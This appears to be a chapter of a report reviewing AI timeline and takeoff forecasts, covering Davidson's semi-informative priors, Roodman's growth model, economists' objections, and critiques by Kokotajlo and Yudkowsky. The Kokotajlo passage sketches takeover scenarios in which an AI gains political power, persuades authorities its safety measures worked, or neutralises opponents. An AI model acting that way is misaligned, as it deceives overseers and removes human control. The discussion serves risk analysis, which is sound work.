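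The start date makes surprisingly little difference. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a brain has, raises the chance from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 3.1% when Davidson weights each year by technological progress, measured by French output per person. With that weighting, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to only 139 modern years. If a year in antiquity counted as much as a year of modern research, the chance would be 0.22%.

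### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude unit for a trial, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. In the second version of the model, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. Davidson uses percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires.

He connects this choice to a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of researchers and *R* the total researcher-years so far. Then

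d*A*/d*t* = *δL* *A*^φ, with φ < 1

where *δ* is a constant and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new work. Solving the equation makes *A* proportional to *R* raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, *A* grows with the square of *R*, and every 1% increase in research raises the level of technology by 2.01%. Davidson then assumes that each percentage increase in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

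To set that chance, he assumes the calendar-year figures would be right for a field growing at an ordinary rate. He takes that rate to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. Judging by its published papers, AI grew at about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 failed years become about 159, and the next 16 become about 40. The formula gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

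In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop one AI system. Davidson starts with the amount a dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, computation had become cheaper by 11 orders of magnitude and GPT-3's training had cost about $4.6 million, so the largest amount had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude. To convert this growth into research effort, he uses the 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image classifiers that Cotra also used. That gain, about 5.5 doublings, took seven years, during which total research effort doubled about once. He therefore treats five doublings of computation as equal to one doubling of research effort.

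On this conversion, the growth in computation up to 2020 counts as about 193 ordinary years of failed research. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If the largest training run costs $100 million by then, the further growth in computation adds about 37 ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7%. If it costs $100 billion, the growth adds about 69 years, and the chance is 12%.

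He also tried three distributions that borrow quantities from biology. One gives AGI an even chance by 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation in a human brain from birth to age 30, and produces a 12% chance by 2036. Another gives it an even chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's figure for evolution, and produces about 17%. The harder requirement gives the higher chance because the second distribution starts counting trials only at 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks of debugging. GPT-3 had used 300 times that amount, so few trials had failed by then. The first distribution had put half its probability on amounts of computation already reached by 2020. The third spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ and gives 22%. Davidson averages all of these to get 15% for the computation version.

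### From three versions to 8%

Davidson combines the versions by giving each an initial weight, reserving some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and updating the weights on the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
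| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Largest training budget in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The update reduces the weight on versions that made AGI by 2020 likely. For example, if someone divides their belief equally between first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 per year, a simple average of the three forecasts gives a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036. But 64 failures are much less likely under 1/10 than under the other two values, so the update cuts the share of belief in 1/10 from a third to 7%, and the forecast falls to 5.4%.

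A higher first-trial probability can even lead to a lower probability of AGI by 2036. Someone who starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and a first-trial probability of 1/10 if it is possible, should be 67% sure by 2020 that it's impossible. They should then assign a 5.9% chance to AGI by 2036, compared with 7.9% if they had started with a first-trial probability of 1/50.

Davidson set the weights by intuition and published a tool that lets readers enter their own. His forecasts beyond 2036 are even cruder. In the central case, the largest training budget rises to $1 billion by 2036 and then stays flat for the rest of the century, while growth in the number of researchers drops from 11% a year to about 4%. Cotra had expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. Flat budgets help explain why Davidson's probability takes 64 years to rise from 8% to 20%.

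In a later comparison of forecasting models, Epoch AI put the median date of Davidson's model after 2100, compared with 2052 for Cotra's biological anchors model. Epoch AI's staff rated Davidson's the best of the outside-view models, but gave it an average weight of 0.28, compared with 0.50 for Cotra's. Models like Davidson's put a lot of probability on dates centuries away. Epoch AI thinks this mostly reflects futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs, whereas Cotra's approach extrapolates inputs that people already understand.

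### A jump on any trial

On each trial AGI either arrives or doesn't, and no variable in Davidson's model tracks how capable AI is before then. A year without AGI might end with programs that can do little besides play chess, or with programs that have every human skill but one. The chance of AGI in the next year is the same in both cases. So the model allows but doesn't require a jump on any trial. Davidson's definition also counts a collection of narrow programs as AGI if together they can do virtually any cognitive task, and developers could assemble such a collection over decades.

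The chance of success changes smoothly. In the calendar-year version, it falls gradually from 1/364 in 2021 to 1/379 in 2036. Davidson thinks that someone in 1956 would have had no good reason to single out a particular year. His forecasts of research effort follow steady growth rates, and the economic model adds a level of technology that rises smoothly with research. But that level doesn't determine when AGI arrives, because any 1% increase could produce AGI.

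The method isn't much use for estimating takeoff speed either, because that requires estimating the time between two milestones, such as AI that can do a fifth of all jobs and AI that can do all of them. Davidson concedes that his judgments about the inputs probably wouldn't respond to small changes in the definition of AGI. Two milestones with similar definitions could therefore get almost the same forecast, regardless of the actual time between them.

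Continuity matters more once the forecaster adds evidence that the report leaves out. Davidson acknowledges that his near-term probabilities are too high, because the AI systems of 2020 were nowhere near AGI. If that evidence rules out AGI before the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. A forecaster who thinks AI could improve in sudden leaps can't rule out as many years as one who expects steady progress.

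The high budget also assumes some gradual progress. Davidson considers a $100 billion training run plausible only if earlier investments have paid off, so useful systems would have to come first, though the calculation takes the budget as given.

### Several goals instead of one

In the basic model, as seen from 1956, AGI is more likely to arrive in the first year than in any other single year. Davidson tried to correct this by dividing AGI into several independent goals, each with its own series of trials, and counting AGI as built once researchers have reached all of them.

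Suppose there are two goals, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of reaching both in the first year is 1/10,000, far below 1/300, but the chance of reaching both within a century is still about 25%. The chance of having both by 2020 is (64/163)², or 15.4%, and by 2036 it is (80/179)², or 20.0%. Given that at least one was still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

(0.200 − 0.154) / (1 − 0.154) ≈ 5.4%

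This is higher than the 4.2% for a single goal because probability has shifted from the early years to later ones. With 100 goals, the figure is 6.9%.

Davidson also simulated a sequence of steps, each of which researchers must finish before starting the next. The yearly chance stays low for longer and then rises further. With ten steps, it overtakes the basic model after about 50 years, and by then the two differ by less than a factor of two. They agree so closely because the isolated forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain and can't rule out that researchers have already finished nine of the ten.

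Whether these versions describe a gradual path depends on what the goals are. One of Davidson's examples is a list of jobs, such as driving, teaching and consulting. If AI masters them one at a time, society changes a little with each, and the last one need not cause a dramatic change. Another example is a list of prerequisites, including good memory, planning and efficient learning. If none of these is very useful without the others, the final breakthrough could change society abruptly. The calculation is the same in both cases, and Davidson doesn't assign economic effects to the intermediate goals.

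### Objections to the trials

The obvious objection is that research, unlike a lottery, doesn't have a constant chance of success. An engineer in 1905 had no chance of building a jet airliner that year because too much of the necessary technology was missing. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, calls the constant chance of success a "somewhat dubious assumption". It adds that the choice of comparable technologies makes a very big difference to the conclusions.

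Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. A forecaster who dislikes it can start counting later than 1956, or use several goals or steps. His main defence, in Appendix 12, is that the assumption doesn't matter much. He treats the trials as a way of generating a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI requires, and asks whether a different distribution would change the answer. With one virtual success, the probability in 1956 that AGI would arrive on trial *n* is approximately

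*β* / (*β* + *n*)²

where *β* is *N* − 1, or 299 in the central case. The curve starts near 1/300 and takes about 300 years to fall to a quarter of that height. If it didn't fall at all, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.3% instead of 4.2%. If it fell faster, with half a virtual success, the chance would be 3.6%. Moving probability out of the early years, as the versions with several goals do, gives at most 6.9%. Since all of these are within a factor of two of 4.2%, Davidson concludes that his inputs drive the result and the shape of the curve does not. He admits that the argument isn't watertight and lists other distributions that he hadn't tried.

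The defence works if the forecaster keeps the chance of success in the first century at about 25% and knows nothing about how much work remains. Knowledge of the remaining work can change the answer by far more than a factor of two. Suppose researchers have pursued three independent goals since 1956 without reaching any of them. Even with Laplace's generous 50% first-trial probability for each, the chance of reaching all three by 2036 is 0.2³, or 0.8%, rising to 22% by 2120. Davidson leaves this case out of his estimate because it requires a judgment about the state of AI. He also warns that independence is a very strong assumption. Under it, having reached 997 goals out of 1,000 would not raise the model's probability of reaching the last three.

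Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, thought it gave too little attention to changes over time. He argued that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster should recalculate after each one. A government hostile to AI research, or a country that attacked a rival to stop it from getting AGI first, would also change the odds. Halpern expected that ten clever people could think of many more factors, and he wanted the model to allow for those nobody had thought of. He accepted that if the aim was a single estimate, Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any.

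Halpern's deeper objection was to using a single estimate at all. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half of landing heads, though we know much more about the first. He wanted to keep a set of probabilities, each with its own weight, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case weighted regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative.

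Davidson replied with an example about funding. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is far off under four of five equally credible views and near under the fifth. The expected value of investing is 3/5, less than 1, so a funder who maximises expected value does not invest. But the maximum regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so a funder who follows Halpern's rule invests.

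## The economic growth reports of 2020 and 2021

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth and gave it about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. Economists who forecast that far ahead mostly expect output per person to rise by 1–2% a year. If they have strong grounds for this forecast, transformative AI isn't coming this century, however cheap computation becomes. Davidson wrote his growth report partly to find out whether those grounds are strong. He built on a model of world output that his colleague David Roodman had published a year earlier.

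### Growth that rises with output

Roodman's main data series starts in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people each living on $400 a year at 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion in total. It ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion, twice the figure for 2000. The earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so an exponential curve fits this history badly.

The fit is much better if the growth rate rises with output. In Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the starting point is an equation that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied to world population in 1960:

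d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1 + *b*)

Here *Y* is output and *a* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *aY*^*b*. If *b* is zero, growth is constant. If *b* is 0.55, the value Roodman prefers, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

Whenever *b* is above zero in the equation, *Y* reaches infinity at a definite date. Von Foerster's group gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date for population, evidently as a joke. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

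Roodman uses an example to explain why growth might accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double the labour, capital and skills. This is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. If they also double technology, each copy becomes twice as productive, and output quadruples. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. This triples every input and makes output nine times as large.

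Technology makes the difference because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Two factories need two sets of machines but can share one design.

Economists usually rule out runaway growth by assumption in their models. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, people reinvest output in machines, but the number of workers and the level of technology grow at fixed rates that the economist chooses, which keeps the whole economy growing steadily. Roodman shows that if output feeds back into every input, steady growth essentially never happens, and output either dwindles or accelerates without limit.

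### Shocks, and a date for infinity

History also includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions. To represent them, Roodman adds a random term, using mathematics that is common in finance:

d*Y* = (*aY*^(1 + *b*) + *δY*) d*t* + *σ*√(*Y* × *Y*^(1 + *b*)) d*W*

The *δ* term allows for a steady loss (or gain) unrelated to reinvestment. In the last term, which is random, d*W* is a tiny step in a random walk and *σ* sets how large the shocks are. A shock changes output, which changes the growth rate from then on, so a single plague can delay all later growth. In one of Roodman's simulated histories, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, and in others it is still finite in 5000 CE.

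Roodman chose the constants that make each observation most probable, given the one before it. He did this for four versions of the data:

| Data used | Estimate of *b* | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | not stated |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

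He mildly prefers the last version. It leaves out the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them, and it is less sensitive to short-term fluctuations since 1950. The standard error on its estimate of *b* is 0.05. In 10,000 simulated histories that start from the output of 10,000 BCE, the real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

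In Roodman's fitted model, starting from the output of 2019, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the 95% range for the date when it does is 2047 plus or minus 16 years. The model includes random shocks, which Roodman had hoped would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

He doesn't believe this literally. New ideas take time to spread, and such delays prevent infinite output, though not extremely large output. The economy also depends on a limited flow of energy. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He reads the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could change drastically in either direction. If growth does take off again, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause, but no variable in his equation represents AI.

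The model's errors cluster in time, which matters for continuity. Roodman refitted the model at each date, using only earlier data, and checked whether the next observation fell within the expected range. Output in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, highs and lows would come in no particular order. Three very high values in a row suggest that the industrial revolution was a break with earlier history, though one that took more than a century.

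### From the growth curve to slow takeoff

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff also concerns world output, so Roodman's curve can be checked against it. The derivation below is not Roodman's. It uses the simple equation, without shocks or the *δ* term.

Let *T* be the date at which output becomes infinite. Solving the equation gives

*Y* = (*ab*(*T* − *t*))^(−1/*b*)

and the growth rate at time *t* is

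1 / (*b*(*T* − *t*))

so growth is inversely proportional to the time left. For output to double, the time left has to shrink by a factor of 2^(−*b*). With *b* at 0.55, that factor is 0.68. If one doubling takes four years, the next takes 2.7, then 1.9, then 1.3.

A doubling that starts with *τ* years left lasts *τ*(1 − 2^(−*b*)) years. The one-year doubling therefore starts when the time left is

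1 / (1 − 2^(−*b*))

The four-year doubling starts with four times as long left, and by its end this has shrunk by the factor 2^(−*b*), to

4 × 2^(−*b*) / (1 − 2^(−*b*))

Takeoff is slow if the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling starts, which requires 4 × 2^(−*b*) to be greater than 1. This is true whenever *b* is less than 2.

| *b* | Four-year doubling ends | One-year doubling starts | Gap |
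|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 11.5 years before *T* | 3.9 years before *T* | 7.6 years |
| 0.55 | 8.6 years before *T* | 3.2 years before *T* | 5.5 years |
| 0.63 | 7.3 years before *T* | 2.8 years before *T* | 4.5 years |
| 2 | 1.3 years before *T* | 1.3 years before *T* | none |
| 3 | 0.6 years before *T* | 1.1 years before *T* | overlap |

Roodman's estimates of *b* for world output are all far below 2, so on his curve the four-year doubling ends years before the one-year doubling starts. That makes the takeoff slow, but only by this definition. With *b* at 0.55, output grows about twelvefold in the nine and a half years between the start of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling.

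Roodman assumes continuity in the stricter sense. His equation is smooth, and even his random walk has no gaps, so output can change direction sharply but can't jump. Slow takeoff follows from the smooth equation together with the value of *b* that Roodman estimated from data, most of them from before 1900. Smoothness alone isn't enough, because a smooth curve with *b* at 3 would give a fast takeoff. With shocks, an individual path could break the rule if, for instance, output fell by half and recovered within a year.

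The smooth curve also describes the present poorly. With *b* at 0.55 and *T* at 2047, it implies that output should have grown by nearly 7% in 2020, more than twice the usual modern rate. Anyone who uses Roodman's curve as evidence for a slow takeoff has to explain why the economy fell behind the curve and why it would catch up.

### Ideas, people and the break around 1880

Davidson thinks growth accelerated for most of history because of a feedback loop. New ideas, such as better ways to farm, allowed people to produce more. The extra output fed a larger population, which came up with more ideas.

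Davidson illustrates this by supposing that every hundred ideas allow the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to have the first hundred. The next hundred might take 1,000 years, since there are now more people thinking, and the hundred after that only 300.

Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas still made people richer but no longer led them to have more children, so the loop broke. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate of about 2% a year.

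Even constant growth has required rapidly growing research effort. In the research equation from Davidson's earlier report, the exponent φ measures how much past progress helps new research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about −2.1 for the United States, meaning each improvement makes the next one much harder. At that value, research has to grow by about 3.1% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. The number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century. Davidson gives this kind of explanation for modern growth a probability of about 75%. If it is right and nothing else changes, growth will slow. He gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only about every 50 years, which is growth of 1.4% a year.

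AI could restore the loop if it can replace human workers. Davidson imagines Google announcing tomorrow that it has robots able to do any human job more cheaply than a person. Companies could then use their profits to build more workers. More output would again lead to more workers, who would produce more ideas.

He finds the same result in ordinary growth models. Normally, extra machines become less and less useful because there are only so many people to operate them. If machines can also do the operating, output is simply *AK*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is what one unit of them produces in a year. If people reinvest a share *s* of output and a fraction *δ* of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

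*sA* − *δ*

Suppose that each year people reinvest a quarter of output in machinery and 5% of the machinery wears out. If a unit of machinery produces half a unit of output a year, the stock of machinery grows by 7.5% a year. If better technology raises that output to one and a half units, the stock grows by 32.5% a year. As long as technology keeps improving, growth keeps rising, even if ideas are getting much harder to find.

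### Work that machines can't do

This result depends on machines doing every task. Davidson takes the main objection from a 2017 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which producing anything requires many different tasks and none can fully replace another. In his example, machines make bread and cheese almost instantly, but a person has to put the sandwiches together, so production is only as fast as that person. Similarly, farming was once a very large share of the economy but is now so productive that further gains hardly affect total growth.

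How much AI raises growth then depends on how fast it automates the remaining tasks. If it automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is higher than before but constant. If that fraction rises, with total automation going from 0% to 50%, then 80%, then 95%, growth can accelerate even if automation never reaches 100%. If people must always do some tasks, the acceleration eventually ends.

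Growth could still be explosive for several years before slowing down. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of all work at negligible cost, people have to do the last tenth, and everyone moves into that work. Output can then rise at most tenfold. At 30% a year, which meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth, a tenfold rise takes nearly nine years.

Davidson thinks AI could produce 30% growth only by speeding up automation across a very wide range of work, including research and deploying new technology. He gives more than a 30% chance that such AI arrives in time for explosive growth by 2100 and, if it does, more than a one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows. Multiplying these gives the report's headline probability of more than 10%. An appendix gives his own current estimate as about 30%, so the headline figure is best read as a lower bound.

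### What Davidson leaves open

Davidson asks whether world output will grow by more than 30% in any year before 2100. The answer would be the same whether growth rose to that rate over half a century or all at once.

His feedback loop suggests that growth would accelerate gradually once the loop is running, but he doesn't say in the report how gradually AI would become able to run it. The models he discusses take the rate at which AI automates tasks as an input, which he names as one of their weaknesses. In his Google example, AI gains the ability overnight. Growth might then rise abruptly too, or the rise might take years while companies built the robots.

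Davidson also considers a theory in which growth changes in steps. The economist Robin Hanson described world output as a series of exponential phases (hunting, farming and industry), each much faster than the one before. Hanson used the size of the earlier steps to predict the next, and tentatively expected it by 2100, with output doubling every two weeks or less. Davidson doubts that anyone can predict a step from so few examples, but he argues that someone who believes in steps has no good reason to think the final step has already happened.

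Davidson built a variant of Roodman's model to deal with the gap between its curve and actual growth. The variant starts from the growth rate of the past 20 years and lets it change gradually. This moves the median year in which growth first exceeds 30% from 2043 to 2082 and widens the 80% range from 2034–2065 to 2035–2870. If AI can't affect the growth rate for another three decades, he would move the median to about 2110. The variant assumes gradual change even more directly than Roodman's model does, since it ties each period's growth to the growth before it. Davidson calls it most useful as an outside view, and he bases his own probability mainly on the argument about AI and labour.

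### The economists' objections

Other economists gave explosive growth very little chance. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. Respondents were shown data for the twentieth century only, and the survey didn't mention AI or ask about extreme outcomes. The results therefore reflect economists' default expectations rather than their views on Davidson's argument.

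Benjamin Jones, one of the report's reviewers, did address the argument, and he thought 30% growth very unlikely. He first objected to Davidson's claim that nobody should rule out another tenfold rise in growth, since growth had already risen tenfold between 1400 and 1900, from 0.3% to 3%. He said this ratio depends on the early growth rate, which is very uncertain. If that rate was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The history clearly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

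Davidson accepted part of this and said he would rely less on the ratio. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. His reply counters the claim that 30% growth is impossible because nobody has seen it, but it does little to show that such growth is likely.

Jones also wrote that after 25 years of 30% annual growth, people would be about a thousand times richer (about 700 times, without his rounding). Americans today are only about a hundred times above the level at which people starve. He added that companies would have to replace most of their equipment every few years, and that owners of the old equipment and workers whose skills became worthless would try to stop them.

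Davidson suggested a route to fast growth that needs less rebuilding. Some people already spend more than $1 million a year, about a hundred times the average income. If AI gave everyone that standard of living within 18 years, output per person would have grown by about 30% a year. This shows that people could use that much more output without any new kinds of products. It is weaker evidence on whether builders, hospitals and mines could supply it in 18 years.

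The two disagreed most about bottlenecks. Jones described a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. This has little effect on the economy because corn has become cheap. The number of calculations a dollar buys has been growing by over 30% a year, yet economic growth in the United States has if anything slowed. He also argued that automating a task isn't enough, since more machines don't always give people more of what they want. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires new inventions, and inventors have to run experiments, which take time however clever the theorist is.

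Davidson replied that AI able to learn like the best people could become expert in medicine, law, teaching or engineering, and companies could then run as many copies as they liked. It could also guide workers through practical jobs in real time. Cheap expertise would eventually make up a smaller share of the economy, as corn did, but he expected output to rise greatly first. He put the probability that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth below 50%, but admitted he had spent little time on the question. Another reviewer, Anton Korinek, suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it trades with does not.

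Some of this disagreement can be tested with data. William Nordhaus searched American data up to about 2014 for seven signs that computing was about to speed up growth, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Five were absent. The other two were moving in the right direction, but so slowly that extending the trends gives explosive growth only around 2100. Because of this, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 but barely changed it for the second half of the century. He thought data on machine learning alone might give an earlier warning.

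Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, addressed the same question in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. Much like Davidson, they concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

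In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, a simulation in which investors pay for computation, more effective compute allows AI to do more tasks, and the extra output funds further investment. Adjustment costs limit how fast investment can grow. GATE links growth to the development of AI much more closely than Roodman's equation or Davidson's report. But it can't be used to test whether abilities will arrive in a jump, because its designers chose a function that makes the share of tasks AI can do rise smoothly with effective compute.

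### How much the ancient data show

Roodman's curve and Davidson's loop both imply that growth was speeding up long before the industrial revolution. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed drafts of the growth report, doubts this. Davidson describes Garfinkel's view as being that growth may have sped up only once, gradually, between about 1500 and 1900, and that new ideas were not the main driver of growth before then.

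The data can't settle the matter. Roodman takes the margin of error to be 100% for 10,000 BCE and still 75% for the year 1. For most dates before 1500, there are estimates of population but not of income, so he assumed that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

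He tested how much these errors matter by moving all the figures to one end of their range and then to the other, changing the oldest figures most. The median date for infinite output moved only from 2047 to 2050 in one case and 2043 in the other. This shows that the date is robust to errors in the data if the equation is right, but Garfinkel doubts the equation. Growth was certainly much slower in the distant past than it is now, so an equation in which growth depends on output will show acceleration wherever the ancient figures lie in their ranges.

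Davidson ran a more informative test himself, refitting Roodman's model to shorter and shorter stretches of history. The model still gave more than a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 when fitted to data from 1300 onwards, but not when fitted to data from 1600 onwards. Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, which would remove much of the evidence for Roodman's curve.

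He finds some independent support in work by the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from one another after the last ice age: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their populations had in 10,000 BCE, as expected if the loop operated. The probability of this match occurring by chance is 1 in 120. But the larger regions also differed in other ways that could explain part of the ranking. Eurasia, for example, seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

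Davidson concludes that the loop probably mattered but wasn't the only factor. His case for explosive growth holds even if Garfinkel is right, because the models of modern growth also produce explosive growth when machines can replace workers. The case for a slow takeoff based on Roodman's curve depends more on Garfinkel being wrong, because it assumes that growth followed one equation for thousands of years and will return to it.

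### Is output the right thing to measure?

All of this treats faster growth as the sign of a takeoff. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that the most important event might come before growth speeds up. He calls this event the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI, but they might require different abilities and follow after different delays, so there is no particular reason for them to happen together.

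Kokotajlo lists several ways in which humans could lose control to AI before economic growth accelerates. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take years. Gaining political power might be quicker. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to do it, whereas AI can't replace most workers until it is cheaper than they are. An AI might not need to seize power if it could persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so that the technology had little effect on output.

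Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and this would already have been very hard for anyone else to reverse. World output was still on its old trend, and growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. He warns against relying too much on the comparison, but the example shows that power can shift decisively without any sign in the growth figures.

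Two of his scenarios show how far Christiano's definition could mislead. In one, profitable AI products appear years before the dangerous systems, many companies compete, and small accidents alarm the public. But the products spread slowly, and far more powerful AI arrives before they affect output. Growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without a four-year doubling in between, so the definition makes this a fast takeoff, although most people would call it gradual.

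In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and quickly builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, but too expensive to replace many workers. Output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so this counts as a slow takeoff under the definition, even though people lose control almost at once.

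An obvious reply is that there are many more ways to be useful than to take over the world, so AI should noticeably raise output before it becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo answers that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human work to affect world growth, and that by then it might well be able to take over. The 30% figure is a guess, and growth would give more warning than he expects if automating a much smaller share measurably affected it, or if a takeover required nearly every human skill.

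Yudkowsky's point about regulation is also a reason not to measure takeoff by economic output. The later forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* gives housing and medicine as examples of fields that governments might keep AI from changing.

Kokotajlo prefers to define a slow takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return. These include whether there are smaller failures to learn from, how varied the systems are, how worried people have become, how many projects are near the frontier and how strange the world already looks. These conditions are closer to what a funder needs to know, but they are hard to measure, and observers could disagree about them even afterwards. He accepts that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a better guide than world output, since investors can react to a new ability long before it spreads through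 the economy.

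## The argument of 2020–2022 over whether compute trends can forecast AI

Kokotajlo distrusted world output as a measure of takeoff, but he thought Cotra's method was the best way to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought it was almost useless for estimating the date. They and several others argued publicly over Cotra's report until 2022, mostly about dates. Continuity came up mainly when Yudkowsky denied that the computation needed to build AGI falls at a steady rate.

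### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, presented his case as a dialogue with earlier forecasters and an imagined spokesperson for Open Philanthropy. He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988, from the workings of the retina, that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec expected human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Some years after Moravec, someone on the internet added up the computation in all of evolution, got about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was far off. This person thought Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a brain but left out the computation needed to design one. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had merely made another correction of the same kind.

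He thinks the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. We have a graph of only the first. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew the law was exactly true, we couldn't use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows today's minimum.

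Moravec's record may be better than Yudkowsky suggests. In the comments on the essay, Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec expected the necessary computer to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of major effects between those dates. Another reader cited a page of Moravec's book where he predicted human equivalence in 40 years, in 2028.

Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect count of the brain's operations wouldn't help forecast AGI, because a machine will use computation differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, since brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. They probably use computation differently too. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain relies on huge numbers of slow parts working in parallel, while a chip can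 do a long series of very fast steps. Yudkowsky thinks people take the computation comparison more seriously than the energy one only because they know less about how brains and chips use computation.

Finally, he argues that a new method can make the old measure irrelevant. Chess programs in Moravec's day searched through possible moves and had no training phase that took much computation, so Moravec had no reason to estimate training computation. As late as 2007, the winners of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Nobody yet knew how to use that much computation to make one better model. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later made this possible.

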